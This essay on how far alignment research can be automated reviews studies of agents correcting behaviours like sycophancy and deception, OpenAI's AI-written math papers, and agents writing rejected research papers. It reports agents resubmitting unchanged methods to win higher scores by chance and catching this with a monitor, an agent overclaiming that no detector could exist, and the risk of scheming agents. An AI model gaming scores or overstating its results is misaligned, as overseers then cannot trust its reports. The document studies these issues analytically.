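Researchers have to choose what to measure. They can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they measure proxies, such as scores on honesty tests. An agent can run the test and report an exact score, but someone has to judge how well the score predicts behaviour elsewhere. Running the experiment also requires smaller judgments. An agent that searches a model for misbehaviour has to pick which behaviours to look for, build a setting that might provoke them and interpret ambiguous transcripts.

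The other is combining pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason. In an invented example, ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if the next agent is harmless as if it is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent results would make the odds 3¹⁰ to 1 that it is harmless, or about 59,000 to 1. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming agent would produce these results as readily as a harmless one. The odds are then only about 10 to 1, and more papers that rely on the theory can't raise them above that.

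A science-only AI could do that calculation once somebody had listed which papers share which assumptions. Making the list is the fuzzy part, and some shared assumptions have gone unnoticed.

People make these mistakes too, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives reasons to expect worse from AI agents. Training an agent to win human approval tends to leave in the errors that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later work eventually corrects such errors, but in alignment research people might deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds them.

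The crisp-fuzzy division doesn't match the coding sheet, since some crisp tasks need human data and some fuzzy ones don't. For those tasks, the two labels lead to opposite predictions about what AI can do.

### What Carlsmith, Africa and Leike expect

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For what he calls "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement improved. For normal science, in which he includes mathematics, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. They evaluate conceptual research mostly by thinking about it, and he considers humanity's record there much weaker. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it. On this view, experiments on language models should be among the first alignment work that AI takes over, even though they fail the coding sheet, and conceptual problems about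 agents should be among the last, even though many of them pass.

Africa names five properties that determine how quickly AI automates a task: how easily someone can check the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the task draws on. He doesn't include dependence on people. In March 2026 he expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months.

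He expected much less progress in formalization. A model can suggest 20 ways to make a vague concern precise, but he thought people still had to judge which version captured it. He guessed that this kind of help might give roughly a twofold improvement, with no sudden change within 18 months. He admitted that his evidence was thin and asked readers to tell him of any good benchmark for the skill.

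Leike, who works at Anthropic, is more hopeful. He accepts that an automated project contains many fuzzy decisions but thinks most of them don't matter much. He also expects people to keep checking the important results for a while, so they could notice and correct errors that many agents share. An AI that does research at a human level wouldn't need to go far beyond what people can judge, so developers could train it on data from alignment researchers. He concedes that improving models' performance on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weak points, and that the field hasn't made much progress on it.

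Leike and the institute disagree largely about how often a small, unchecked judgment matters, and neither has measured this. Leike's proposed remedy also wouldn't be available to a science-only AI, because it relies on data about how alignment researchers work, which are data about how people think.

### Tasks with a measurable target

The clearest success in automating alignment research is in work that fails the coding sheet's criteria. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, social bias and compliance with disguised harmful requests. All ten fail the criterion on human data because the small models learned from human text.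 Several also require a value judgment, such as which requests are harmful.

For each behaviour, four agents surveyed the literature and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and got back its scores on three to five benchmarks. It never saw the test questions. A separate model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

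fraction of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, so they couldn't do well by improving only one benchmark. A method that closed 0.8 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.2 on another would score 0.4, but one that closed 0.8 and 0 would score 0. A method also failed if it clearly lowered the model's general abilities.

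For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents knew nothing about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The small models also behaved better in nearly all the simulated conversations meant to provoke the behaviour.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas. The researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. It seems more informative that 30 agent runs that began from the human ideas did about as well as 30 in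 which the agents chose their own direction.

In a harder test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten behaviours. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, so replication by an outside group would be valuable.

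The label "formalizable" should predict AI success best in mathematics, where every problem belongs in the strict count. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model wrote most of the material. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. If all 372 are among those problems, the release covers about 9% of them. The success rate could be higher, since OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results, or lower, since some published proofs may be wrong.

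OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. OpenAI therefore withdrew or revised 17 of the 722, or 2.4%, but that includes only the flaws that someone found quickly. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the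 thousands.

Lean can check that an argument proves a formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result may therefore still be correct, but people had to compare the two versions to find the mismatch. Africa thinks models can't yet make this kind of judgment for themselves.

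Some correct proofs may also be of little use. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. An unreadable proof can still settle a question in pure mathematics, but to use a theorem in alignment, engineers would have to understand its assumptions well enough to tell whether their system meets them.

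### Open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without giving them a score to improve. They took the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers, had an agent write its own paper on it, and asked people who had written the originals to grade the result. One question was about the structure of language models' "personas" and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was meant for.

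The persona question does not meet the coding sheet's criteria because it is about language models. The question about tables seems to belong in the broad count because it is a form of distributional shift that a researcher could study on generated data.

Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credit for GPUs. The agents surveyed the literature, fixed problems with rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed collaborators beforehand, nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

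The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human authors first tried, but abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When the other agent's attempts at a detector failed, it wrote a paper claiming that no such detector could exist. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this inference "highly non-scientific".

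A second copy of the model, acting as a reviewer, repeatedly recommended rejection and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and each left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. Two questions are still a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, a bias they disclose. Africa reviewed the persona paper, so its rejection isn't independent support for his view that judgment is the bottleneck. The team plans to repeat the exercise with newer models, which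 may do better.

### Labels and outcomes

The next table compares the label each case would get on the coding sheet with what happened. The labels are new and, like the earlier ones, come from a single coder.

| Case | Label | Measurable target? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ten behaviours in small language models (Chen and colleagues) | Neither count | Yes, benchmark scores | Beat the untrained model on all ten and the human ideas on all seven compared |
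| Train an early version of Opus 4.8 (Chen and colleagues) | Neither count | Yes, audit scores | 65%, against 72% for the released model |
| Solve open problems in mathematics (OpenAI) | Strict and broad | Yes, a proof of a stated claim | Results on 372 problems, with Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results; three manuscripts withdrawn |
| Detect unfamiliar data in tables (Kirgis and colleagues) | Broad | No | Engineering done; paper rejected (1 out of 6) |
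| Explain the personas of language models (Kirgis and colleagues) | Neither count | No | Engineering done; paper rejected (2 out of 6) |

If "formalizable" predicted success, the mathematics and the work on tables would have succeeded and the other three would have failed. That matches what happened in two of the five cases, while whether the work had a measurable target correctly predicts all five.

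This is suggestive at best, because there are only five cases and their standards of success differ. Chen and colleagues' agents had to raise scores, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Many of the methods that raised scores were variations on published techniques, so a strict reviewer might have rejected a paper about them. A fairer comparison would have two agents work on the same subject, with one trying to raise the detection rate on a fixed set of altered tables and the other trying to write a publishable paper. If only the first succeeded, it would be much clearer that the target made the difference.

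### Why human-dependent work was easy to automate

The agents did well on sycophancy and social bias because people had already done the work that needed people. They had decided what counts as sycophancy, written the test questions and settled how to score the answers, so an agent only had to find a training method that raised the score. Similarly, in the codings of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", all five problems passed once somebody supplied the objective, and a benchmark is one way to supply it.

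The broad count's 18% of agendas therefore shouldn't be treated as a limit on what AI in general can automate. Much of the other 82% is experiments on language models, and AI agents may be able to do a lot of that work wherever a decent benchmark exists, if they are general-purpose. The *s* in the speed-up formula could be much larger for general-purpose agents than for a science-only AI.

A benchmark makes a task crisp only if it measures the right thing, and deciding whether it does is part of choosing proxies, a problem the institute labels fuzzy. Chen and colleagues' results show why the choice matters. When the agents improved a model on only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalize. In another run, the agents could use only methods that a language model judged novel. The best of these for sycophancy scored at least as well as the ordinary method on the benchmarks, but worse in the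 simulated conversations.

Optimizing a score also rewards cheating. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They also note that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is so new or rare that no benchmark for it exists. If the most dangerous failures are of this kind, the alignment research that is easiest to automate may also matter least.

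The opposite mismatch also occurs, since work that involves no people can be hard for machines. The question about tables is one example, and much of agent foundations may be another, because it still mostly needs good definitions. The broad count includes such problems, so it probably overstates what current systems could finish by themselves. AI's progress in mathematics will do little directly for alignment unless people, or better models, can turn more alignment problems into mathematics.

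Some of these mismatches may not last. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a model that reliably judged research might provide a target for training better researchers. Their reviewing model looked promising, but both papers were bad, so a model that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Africa expects that better ways of checking alignment claims would make formalization easier to automate. Either development would change what AI can do, but not which problems need information about people.

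For a science-only AI, the missing experiment is to repeat this work with a system that knows little about people. Chen and colleagues came closest when they removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, and the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That was a single run, and the agents still knew a lot about people from their training. A better test would compare two models of similar ability, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text without material about people. If the coding sheet correctly identifies which work depends on knowledge of people, the second model should do nearly as well on the mathematics and much worse on sycophancy. If it did nearly as well on both, the sheet would exclude work that a science-only AI could do.
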